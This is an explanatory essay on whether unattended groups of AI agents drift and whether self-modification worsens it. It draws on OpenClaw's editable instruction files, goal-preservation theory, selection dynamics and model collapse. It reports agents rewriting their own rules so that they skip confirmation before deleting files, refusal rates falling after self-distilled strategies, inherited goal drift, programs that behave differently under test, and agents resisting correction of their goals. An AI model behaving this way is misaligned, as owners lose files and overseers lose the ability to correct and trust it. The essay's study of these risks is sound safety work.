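# Do unattended groups of AI agents drift over time, and does letting them modify themselves make it worse?

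## What drift and self-modification mean in a group of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program carries it out, for example by opening a file, sending an email or running a script. The program returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Many agents now run for days or weeks with little human attention. Some work in groups, and some can rewrite the notes, instructions and tools that guide their later behaviour.

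A group of AI agents runs unattended when no person reviews or corrects the agents between the start and the time of measurement. The two questions are whether the behaviour of such a group changes over time, and whether the change is larger when the agents can modify themselves. Both are hard to answer without a clear definition of "drift", because a group can become less careful for largely unrelated reasons that need different fixes. Those reasons depend on what an agent consists of.

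### Weights, context and harness

The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set by training, and they normally stay the same while the model is in use. The context is the text the model takes as input in the current session, including the conversation so far, the results of commands, and messages from other agents. Clearing the session deletes it. The harness is everything around the weights that shapes the agent's behaviour and outlasts a session, such as instruction files, stored memory, tools and skills (a skill is a saved procedure, in text or code, that the agent can reuse). The text of an instruction file enters the context whenever a session starts, but the file itself remains after the session ends.

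*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent system slightly differently, into its architecture (which agent runs when, and who passes work to whom) and, for each agent, a model, a context and a set of tools. It counts stored memory as context, which is a drawback for studying drift because a passing remark and a permanent note fall into the same category. Its definition of self-evolution does separate the two, because an update counts only if it has a lasting effect on how the agent acts. Similarly, self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness or weights. An agent whose behaviour shifts during one long session, and shifts back when the session ends, has not modified itself.

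### An agent that can edit its own instructions

OpenClaw is a common open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own computer or server. Its harness is mostly a folder of plain text files. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that any language model can run on the same files, so an owner can swap the weights and keep the harness.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists the contents of the workspace folder. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the persona and its boundaries, and USER.md records the owner's preferences. All three load in every session. MEMORY.md contains long-term facts and decisions and loads only in private sessions with the owner, so a safety test in a group channel would miss a change to that file. Daily logs and skills have their own folders.

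The agent can edit all of this, and the defaults encourage it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request to tell the user about any edit. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* directs the agent to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill after it learns a lesson, with no request to tell the user. It also recommends a scheduled review every few days, in which the agent condenses recent daily notes into USER.md and MEMORY.md.

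Suppose an owner complains that the agent asked twice before deleting some old screenshots. The agent writes this in the daily log. At the next review it turns the note into a standing preference, using a template that asks for undated commands beginning with words like "Always" or "Never". The result might be "Never ask before deleting files", which no longer mentions screenshots. The model then receives that sentence at the start of every session, along with a default rule that requires confirmation for destructive actions the user did not request, and it is unclear which of the two it will follow. By default OpenClaw also passes at most 20,000 characters of an instruction file to the model, so an agent that keeps adding lessons can make the file so long that the model no longer receives some of the agent's own rules.

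An agent that can edit its own files can still depend on people to start its work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept six OpenClaw agents running around the clock for two weeks. The agents could change any file in their workspaces, including their operating instructions. A timer woke each agent every 30 minutes to check for work, but people started most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely used the timer to pursue a longer plan unless someone had told them to.

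### How agents in a group affect one another

The simplest channel is a message. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, one session can look up other sessions and send them a message without a request from the user. Delegation is another: OpenAI offers developers a mode in which a root agent hands parts of a task to several subagents and combines their answers, and OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes helpers that run in sessions of their own and report back. Agents can also share files, so that one agent's edit becomes part of another's instructions. And they can copy skills, either from each other or from a public marketplace such as ClawHub, which *ASTELD* (2026) lists as OpenClaw's source of plugins. (A change in something that agents copy onward is a mutation, and the biological analogy has consequences of its own for whether goals survive.)

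These channels differ in how long their effects last. A message stays in the recipient's context only until the session ends, unless the recipient saves it. A copied skill stays in the harness until someone removes it. Delegated work can influence the agent that receives it as well as inform it. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after receiving the work history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal.

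### Where a change can sit, and what undoes it

Suppose a group of ten agents receives the same set of harmful requests on its first day and again a month later. Its refusal rate, the share of those requests that the agents decline, falls from 95% to 80%. At least four different things could explain the drop.

The cause may just be the conversation so far. The agents have kept their sessions open, and each session now contains hundreds of messages in which other agents approved borderline requests. The model continues that pattern. If this is the cause, clearing the sessions returns the rate to 95%.

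Alternatively, the harness may have changed. Suppose one agent saved a lesson that security requests from teammates need no check, the others copied the skill that contains it, and every new session now begins with it. Clearing the sessions does not restore the original rate, but restoring the files from the first day does. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once its context included strategies distilled from its own earlier work, even though the model's weights had not changed.

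Agents can also change their model's weights by training on their own output. Suppose a group retrains its model every week on transcripts of tasks it completed. Those transcripts contain few refusals, so the model learns to refuse less often. Restoring the group's original files won't bring back the earlier refusal rate, because the files now run on a different model. Only restoring the original weights will. If the owners rent the model from a provider, the first explanation to consider is that the provider replaced it. That also changes the weights, but it isn't self-modification.

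The make-up of a group can also change while every agent stays the same. Suppose the group starts new agents on a cheaper model that declines only 45% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the original agents. The new agents work faster, so by the end of the month they handle 30% of requests. The group's refusal rate is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. Resetting each agent to its starting state would not raise the rate, because no agent has left that state. Restoring the rate requires going back to the original roster and division of work. This is a simple form of selection, in which some variants spread because others copy or use them more.

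The table gives the expected refusal rate after each reset. The resets are applied in order and are cumulative.

| Where the change sits | Clear the sessions | Restore the files | Restore the weights | Restore the roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Harness | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Weights | 80% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Make-up of the group | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

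Real cases will be less clear-cut. Clearing the sessions might raise the rate to 83%, then restoring the old files might raise it to 91%, and it might reach 95% only after the old weights are restored. These increases only roughly estimate each cause's share, because the same instruction can affect one model strongly and another not at all, and resetting in a different order would give different increases. Changes also move between places. For example, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compressing a long conversation, and whatever the agent saves moves from the context into the harness.

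Restoring only part of an agent's harness can give the false impression that its earlier behavior is back. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's careful self-description with a decisive one, let it store memories of users who rewarded speed, and then put the careful description back. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restore, so (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 68%, of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks and one model family. It also had no comparison agent that stored the same kind of memories under the careful description, so the memories might have produced much of the effect without any edit. Either way, restoring the description, which is the most visible file, did not restore the whole harness.

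The OpenClaw documentation recommends backing up an agent's workspace under version control, but restoring that backup does not fully reset the agent, because session transcripts, the memory index and some shared skills are stored outside the workspace. The default instructions also let the agent commit its own changes to the backup, so a clean copy has to be kept where the agents cannot write. All members of the group also have to be reset at once, or an agent with old habits will pass them back to the others.

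### Drift against a baseline

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, a benchmark for agents that modify themselves, give a compact definition of the kind of drift that matters most for safety. Fix a distribution of tasks $Q$, where each task $q$ comes with a safety rule $c_q$. Let $\psi$ be 1 if the agent's behaviour $y$ keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Then

$$J_{safe}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; y \sim A(q)}\,[\psi(y, c_q)]$$

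is the expected share of tasks that agent $A$ does without breaking a safety rule. Write $A_0$ for the agent before any self-update and $A_K$ for the same agent after $K$ of them. Safety has declined if

$$J_{safe}(A_K) < J_{safe}(A_0).$$

The definition also applies to a group if $A$ stands for the whole group and $K$ counts the updates of all its members. In the example, every task is a harmful request and the rule is to decline it, so $J_{safe}$ equals the refusal rate and falls from 0.95 to 0.80. On ordinary work, $J_{safe}$ and the refusal rate can differ, because an agent can decline every harmful request and still leak a private document while booking a flight.

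The inequality does not show that the self-updates caused the decline, because other things increase along with the number of updates over a month, including the length of the conversations. Isolating the effect of self-modification requires a paired control, an identical group that gets the same tasks but may not modify itself. If the control falls from 95% to 90%, then 5 of the 15 points lost by the self-modifying group would probably have been lost anyway, and self-modification accounts for about 10.

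It also compares expected values, but a tester observes only a sample of an agent's behavior, which varies between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran unchanged coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Each agent's success rate varied between runs, by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the agent. It varied even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove chance from the model's choice of words. Refusals also vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, responses to between 18% and 28% of the prompts moved between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Larger models may be more consistent.

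Most of that variation cancels out over hundreds of prompts, but not over twenty. With 20 harmful requests, a fall from 95% to 80% means 16 refusals instead of 19. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so chance could easily account for the fall. With 400 requests, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and the same fall is too large to attribute to chance.

A decline measured in one group of agents is real for that group, at least. But a month of interaction is still only one run, no matter how many test questions the agents answer at the end. If one agent happens to save a bad lesson on the second day and the others copy it, the group may score 80% on the final test while an identical group scores 96%. To learn whether groups of this kind tend to decline, researchers have to run several of them from the same starting point.

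### Wandering, direction and goals

Running several identical groups also helps distinguish random wandering from change in one direction. If ten groups all finish between 76% and 84%, something is pushing them the same way, whereas a spread from 60% to 99% means chance events are sending each group off on its own path. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for single models, dividing error into squared bias (the model is consistently wrong in the same way) and variance (it is wrong in a different way each time). In its tests, the share of errors that came from variance grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. The tests sampled a fixed model repeatedly and did not follow anything over weeks, so this is only a hint that long runs diverge at random.

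A group's average can fall even when nothing is pushing it down. A group that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95, so random changes will tend to lower the average. It helps to add a second measure that has room to move in both directions, such as how often the agents ask for confirmation in ordinary work.

Drift is any unintended change in behaviour, measured against a fixed starting point, that exceeds run-to-run noise. Goal drift is a narrower term for a change in what the agent pursues, which should appear consistently across different tasks. Drift in a consistent direction is not enough to establish goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, measures it as deviation from a neutral baseline when the environment offers competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end.

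If the lost refusals in the example all concern passwords, and the shared skill says that the IT team has approved password requests, then the agents' behaviour has changed because they hold a false belief about permissions. Their goals may be unchanged. But if the same agents also skip checks when they write code, overspend to finish purchases sooner and leave failures out of their reports, a shift towards finishing tasks above all else would explain all of these changes, while a false belief about passwords would explain only the lost refusals.

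## Would self-modifying agents keep their goals?

Long before anyone ran language models as agents, theorists asked whether a self-modifying machine would keep its goals, and they developed two arguments with opposite predictions. The first is that an agent will protect its goals, because giving them up looks bad by the standard of its current goals. The second is that a population's behaviour can change even if no member wants it to. Both can be true of the same group, because even if every agent keeps its own goals, the group's behaviour can change when some agents are copied more than others.

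### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He represents goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose an agent values books and considers a rewrite that would make it value burning them. It predicts what its future self would do and scores that future with its current utility function. Because the future self would burn books, the score is very low, and the agent rejects the rewrite. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, because a future self that still pursues the goal will achieve more of it than one that pursues something else.

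In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) still expects such systems to be keen to improve their own algorithms, since a gain in efficiency benefits them for the rest of their existence. An edit that subtly alters their goals does damage for just as long, so he expects them to study themselves closely before they edit anything and to write their goals out explicitly.

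He allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by assigning value to the time during which the stored function is zero. The function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for costly revenge and showing that desire to others. The revenge case is the most relevant to groups because it is the only one that requires other agents.

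Omohundro claimed that even a chess robot would resist being switched off. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University, objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such arguments rest on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are linked. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. I think this is good evidence against the idea that skill alone makes a program protect its goals.

 

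A chess program, however, has no model of an off switch or of its own code, so it can't make the prediction that Omohundro's argument depends on. Whether the argument applies to an agent therefore depends on the agent's abilities.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, answer this with a formal model. At each step the agent picks an action in the world and also picks the policy (the rule that turns its history into its next action) or the utility function that it will use from the next step on. It may make any rewrite at any time. Three kinds of agent differ only in how they calculate the value of an action. In slightly simplified notation,

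$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $u_k$ is the agent's utility function at step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ is calculated as if the agent kept following its present policy, while $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ includes the fact that a rewritten agent will act differently.

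A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how modifying itself would change its behaviour. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and forecasts its behaviour correctly.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games now and would win only 10% after the replacement, because it would no longer care about winning. The three calculations then give these values per game:

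| Agent | No rewrite | Rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1.0 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent's indifference is dangerous because it may wreck itself by accident. For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts acts just as well by the original utility function. Adopting a policy that would ever choose a worse action has a lower value, so an optimal agent doesn't do it. The policy it does adopt is again optimal, so the same argument applies to each later change. Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that rewrites itself only when it strictly gains. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

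So a self-modifying agent keeps its goals only if it foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present utility function. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, knows which of its actions are rewrites, and is the only one that makes them. Even if all this holds, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal if they specified the wrong one. It might also switch off its learning or exploration if these lower its expected utility.

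### Small errors can grow

Perfect optimisation is a demanding assumption, and the guarantee fails without it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices fall short of the best possible by at most $\epsilon$, as valued at the start. After $t$ steps in which it may modify itself, the expected loss of future value can be as large as

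$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most value any agent can attain. The growth comes from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so an agent with a small error today may accept a rewrite that does great damage later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attainable value is 100. The possible loss is about 0.03 at step 100 and about 1 at step 459, and by about step 917 it is the full 100.

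Mistaken knowledge has a milder effect. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, can lose at most 2 of the 100, and this limit doesn't grow with time. The agent never chooses a rewrite that scores lower under its nearly correct utility function.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents will do this badly. They assume that no person corrects the agent, which is unrealistic for most software but fits an unattended run.

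### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

No one appears to have tested these conditions directly on language-model agents, so the comparison has to rest on how such agents work and on a few experiments designed for other purposes.

A language-model agent has no separate utility function to consult or protect. Its goals depend on its weights, harness and context together. OpenClaw's persona file comes closest to a statement of goals, but an ordinary note can change the agent's conduct just as much. An agent might refuse to write "value speed above the owner's interests" into the persona file and still save "Never ask before deleting files" as a useful lesson. It would then be acting like the ignorant agent, making a lasting change to itself without treating it as one.

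An agent also probably can't foresee the effects of its edits. To judge an edit properly, it would have to predict how a new sentence, combined with every other instruction, will affect its model in hundreds of later sessions. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested would have had to predict how strategies from its own past work would affect its refusals. Developers can't reliably predict such effects either, and usually have to run the model to find out.

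For an agent with editable files, the standard for judging edits also changes. The agent judges each edit when it makes it, using a model that already has the earlier edits in its context, whereas a realistic agent evaluates the whole chain of future rewrites by the utility function it has at the start. "Ask before deleting" can become "ask before deleting more than ten files" and then "ask if the files look important", with each change seeming reasonable to an agent that is following the previous version.

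Chance adds to this, because the same model can respond differently to the same situation. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each scheduled review of saving a harmful edit that it would usually reject, and nobody undoes such edits. After 30 reviews, the chance that it has saved at least one is 26%. In a group of ten such agents, the chance that at least one has done so is 95%.

Agents in a group also change one another. Everitt's theorem covers only rewrites that the agent itself chooses, so it doesn't apply when a teammate edits a shared instruction file or when an agent picks up drift from a teammate's work history, as in *Inherited Goal Drift*.

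Language-model agents are therefore not guaranteed to keep their goals, though none of this proves that they will lose them. Their weights normally stay fixed, which probably keeps much of their behavior stable, and an owner can make them more like the realistic kind of agent. For example, a fresh copy of the model could run each edited agent on sample tasks, then judge the proposed edit against the original instructions, stored where the agents can't change them. This would provide some foresight and a fixed standard, but only for edits that go through the check.

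### How a population can change when no member does

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price derived to describe evolution, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

Member $i$ has trait $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ copies in the next round, counting itself if it survives. The group averages are $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{w}$, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in $\bar{z}$ from one round to the next. $\Delta z_i$ is the average trait of member $i$'s copies minus $z_i$.

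The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation is the transmission term, which measures changes between a member and its copies, such as mutations and self-modifications.

Suppose a group has 100 agents. In each round, a scheduling program shuts down some agents and starts replacements from copies of other agents' files. Ninety agents have a skill file that tells them to ask for confirmation before risky steps, and ten have a version that omits this step. The ten finish their work sooner, and because the scheduler copies faster agents more often, it copies each of them 1.2 times as often as each of the others.

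Let $z_i$ be 1 for an agent that skips confirmation and 0 for one that asks. Only the ratio of the copying rates matters, so $w_i$ can be 1.2 for agents that skip confirmation and 1 for those that ask. The average $\bar{w}$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02. The covariance is the average of $w_i z_i$ minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.10 = 0.018. Dividing by 1.02 gives 0.0176. The transmission term is zero because every copy is exact, so the share of agents that skip confirmation rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first round.

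After $t$ rounds, the ratio of skipping agents to asking agents is $(10/90) \times 1.2^t$. This passes 1 once $1.2^t$ exceeds 9, which happens in round 13.

| Round | Share that skips confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 21.7% |
| 10 | 40.8% |
| 12 | 49.8% |
| 13 | 54.3% |
| 20 | 81.0% |
| 30 | 96.3% |

No agent changed its goals or even edited a file. With a smaller advantage of 1.05, the same shift to a majority takes 46 rounds.

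The calculation uses averages, but chance matters a lot while a variant is rare. If the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, a line started by one skipping agent dies out about 69% of the time. Ten such lines all die out only about 2% of the time. The same bad edit may therefore disappear from one group and take over in an identical one.

Self-modification affects the transmission term. If 3% of the agents that ask for confirmation also rewrote their file to skip it in the first round, that would add 0.9 × 0.03 / 1.02, or 0.026, to the share that skip, which is more than selection contributes. Retraining models on their own output would also affect this term, since each round can lose information. Agents can also reduce skipping by repairing the files they inherit. If they restore the confirmation step in more than one in six copies of the skipping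 version, that version declines, because repairing exactly one in six would hold its numbers steady (1.2 × 5/6 = 1).

The two arguments are compatible because an agent that protects its goals keeps its own contribution to the transmission term near zero, but the selection term can still be large. A foresighted agent that cared how the whole group behaved might also oppose the copying, but it would first have to notice that the mix of agents was shifting and then have some influence over the scheduler.

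The split between selection and transmission also depends on whether one counts agents or skill files. If the same 100 agents stay in place and overwrite their skill files with a neighbour's version, no agent has left extra copies of itself, so the whole change falls under transmission when one counts agents. The same events are selection when one counts files. To separate the two, researchers have to record which agent copied which file from whom, as well as how each agent behaves.

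### Does selection favour worse behaviour?

The Price equation applies to dog breeds and web browsers as much as to AI agents, so it can't be used to predict which traits will spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selfish ones will. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of the population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate more than others. He thinks AI agents meet all three because developers will build many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy the most successful. Exact reproduction isn't necessary, since imitation also preserves similarity.

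Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require intent. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it. In his hypothetical story, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The agents with the looser rule tend to outperform the others because they have more options, so competitors have to adopt similar agents or fall behind. He adds that AI generations could pass in minutes, which would leave people little time to respond.

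The skill file that skips confirmation fits this pattern, but a looser rule isn't always an advantage. An owner who loses important files may shut the agent down, which would make the covariance negative.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest biological cases, parents pass small variations to their offspring, and the population changes gradually. AI developers make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rival systems, and choose what to keep with some understanding of the result. This process resembles domestication, in which breeders have often selected animals for docility. A fiercely competitive market can likewise select for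 obedient software. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing autonomously and without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who work on evolutionary biology and AI, challenged the comparison between AI development and domestication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Boudry, they argue that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does. They also argue that many people control how AI is copied, and some of them may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders with different tastes still isn't blind, and that dog breeds arose this way. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, selects among its agents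 using benchmarks that people chose.

Boudry and Friederich make the stronger general argument, since selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions. Their argument is less reassuring for an unattended group. In the 13-round example, people chose the scheduler's criterion because they wanted speed, but they got agents that skip confirmation. A breeder who looks at each litter can reject animals that have an unwanted trait along with the wanted one. If nobody inspects the agents during the run, the scheduler keeps selecting by the criterion people chose, and nobody corrects the side effects.

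### What self-copying programs did

Researchers have observed selection in software for decades. Thomas Ray built Tierra in the early 1990s as a virtual computer in which programs competed for processor time and memory. He wrote the first self-copying program by hand and let its descendants mutate. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that they diversified and developed symbiosis and parasitism. The parasites had lost their own copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. Without the routine, they were shorter and took less time to copy. A comparable agent might carry a skill that assumes a teammate has already done the safety check, which saves it time as long as enough teammates still do the checking.

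*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, describes an attempt to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. The system ran each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population rose anyway, because some organisms had evolved code that responded to the test environment's inputs by not replicating. They passed the test, then replicated quickly outside it. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled comparison, and much of the collection had circulated only by word of mouth. Still, a test that removes whatever fails it also favours anything that passes for the wrong reason. A group that deletes skill files after a failed safety test could similarly end up with files that tell agents to ask for confirmation only in situations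 that resemble the test.

Both examples began with programs that could already copy themselves. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random programs that couldn't. In one version, the simulation repeatedly joined two short programs, ran them as a single program that could overwrite its own text, and separated them again. Self-copying programs tended to appear, even without random background mutation, because the programs kept modifying themselves and each other. Once a program could copy itself, its copies had an advantage over text that couldn't, so selection began even though nothing scored or rewarded the programs.

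Present AI agents share some of the conditions in these systems and lack others:

| Condition | Self-copying programs | Present AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What gets copied | The whole program | Usually skills, notes and instructions, while the weights stay fixed |
| Where variation comes from | Random mutation, or programs overwriting one another | Mostly edits that a model makes to solve a problem |
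| What is scarce | Processor time and memory | Tasks, computing budget and space in the context |
| What decides which variants spread | Success at getting copied | Largely criteria that people set, such as speed or benchmark scores |
| Number of rounds | Often thousands | Perhaps dozens in a run of several weeks |

The small number of rounds protects less than it seems to, because a language model can write an elaborate new skill in one edit, while evolution by small random steps needs many generations to build something as intricate as a parasite. A version with a 20% advantage can then grow from a tenth of the group to a majority in 13 rounds.

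Limits on copying are a stronger safeguard. Tierra's programs could reproduce without anyone's permission, but most AI agents depend on a person or company for their model, computing budget and accounts. Within a group, though, agents may already be able to share skills and start subagents without asking. If an owner blocks both and always divides the work the same way, the selection term is zero, and any change in the group must come from changes in the individual agents.

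## A mathematical argument that closed groups of self-training agents lose their safety training

Individual agents can change by retraining their weights on their own output. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim to prove that a group that keeps doing this without outside input will lose its safety training. In their terms, no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanged safety. They base the argument on model collapse, an effect already known in language models and image generators trained on generated data. Model collapse is real, but the proof has gaps and covers only a narrow class of unattended agents.

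### How retraining loses rare behaviour

Model collapse occurs when a generative model gets worse as each generation trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2024. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), which studies the same effect in coding models, reports that they found an early stage in which errors accumulate and a late stage in which rare events disappear permanently. They saw model collapse in OPT, a language model, and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

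A behaviour can disappear because each model trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs. Suppose a model shows some behaviour once in every 1,000 outputs, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those outputs. The probability that none of them contains the behaviour is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, a successor that copies the frequencies in its training data gives the behaviour a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If the sample instead contains the behaviour two or more times, the successor overuses it. These errors cancel out on average, so the expected frequency stays at 1 in 1,000, but later samples can correct only the overuse.

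The losses therefore add up over the rounds. For a model that copies frequencies and always trains on 1,000 fresh outputs, the chance that a behaviour has vanished is roughly:

| Rounds | Behaviour that starts at 1 in 1,000 | Behaviour that starts at 10 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |
| 20 | 91% | 40% |

Larger samples slow this down a lot. With 10,000 outputs per round, the chance of losing the rarer behaviour in the first round is about 1 in 22,000.

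*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the process to genetic drift, the change in a population due to chance alone. Real language models do more than copy frequencies, but simple ones behave much as the table shows. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives limits on how many distinct words survive each generation when a model treats every word separately, and finds that these limits also fit models that learn longer word sequences.

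In a related result, summarised in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), Xu and colleagues treat the model's parameters as a random walk in which each round adds a random step. With a fixed sample size, the expected squared error eventually grows without limit. If the training method is also biased, the walk has a preferred direction. Without such a bias, groups that started out identical would end up with different parameters, although all of them would tend to lose variety.

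### From lost variety to lost safety

To turn this into an argument about safety, Wang and colleagues need a definition of safe behaviour. They use a reference distribution, $\pi^*$, which assigns each possible output the probability it would have in a system that reflects human values. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of the group's actual outputs in round $t$. Their measure of lost safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

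$$D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions match. It becomes large when the group almost never does something that the reference system does often.

The isolation condition is that the group's parameters in the next round, $\Theta_{t+1}$, depend only on its present parameters, $\Theta_t$, and on samples that the group generates itself. No person corrects the agents and no new data arrives. Whatever the new parameters contain about human values must then have come through the old ones. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

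$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to want agents that ask before deleting files or agents that delete them at once, and trains a group to follow the preferred rule. The group's parameters then hold 1 bit of information about what the developer wanted. If each retraining has a 10% chance of switching the group to the other rule, 0.53 bits remain after one round and 0.32 after two. The agents can't recover the lost information by talking to one another, because none of them has another source for it.

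Losing information is not yet the same as behaving worse, and Wang and colleagues use the sampling effect to connect the two. Let $A$ be a set of safe behaviours. The probability that $N$ samples contain none of them is

$$(1 - P_t(A))^N \le e^{-N P_t(A)}.$$

The group then retrains by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the sampled outputs as probable as possible. If $A$ is missing from the sample, nothing in this calculation directly maintains its probability. Wang and colleagues go on to assume that when neither $A$ nor anything similar appears in the sample, the probability of $A$ obeys

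$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)] \le (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N,$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder. The lost probability goes either to unsafe behaviour or to a smaller range of safe behaviour. In both cases, they argue, the divergence from $\pi^*$ grows.

### Gaps in the proof

The inequality allows the information to stay constant. A closed group can store a copy of its original weights, which preserves all its original information about human values however much it retrains. It can also use the copy to check each update and reject any that makes the agents less safe. The stored model might miss subtle harm, but the theorem is supposed to show that even a perfect check would fail.

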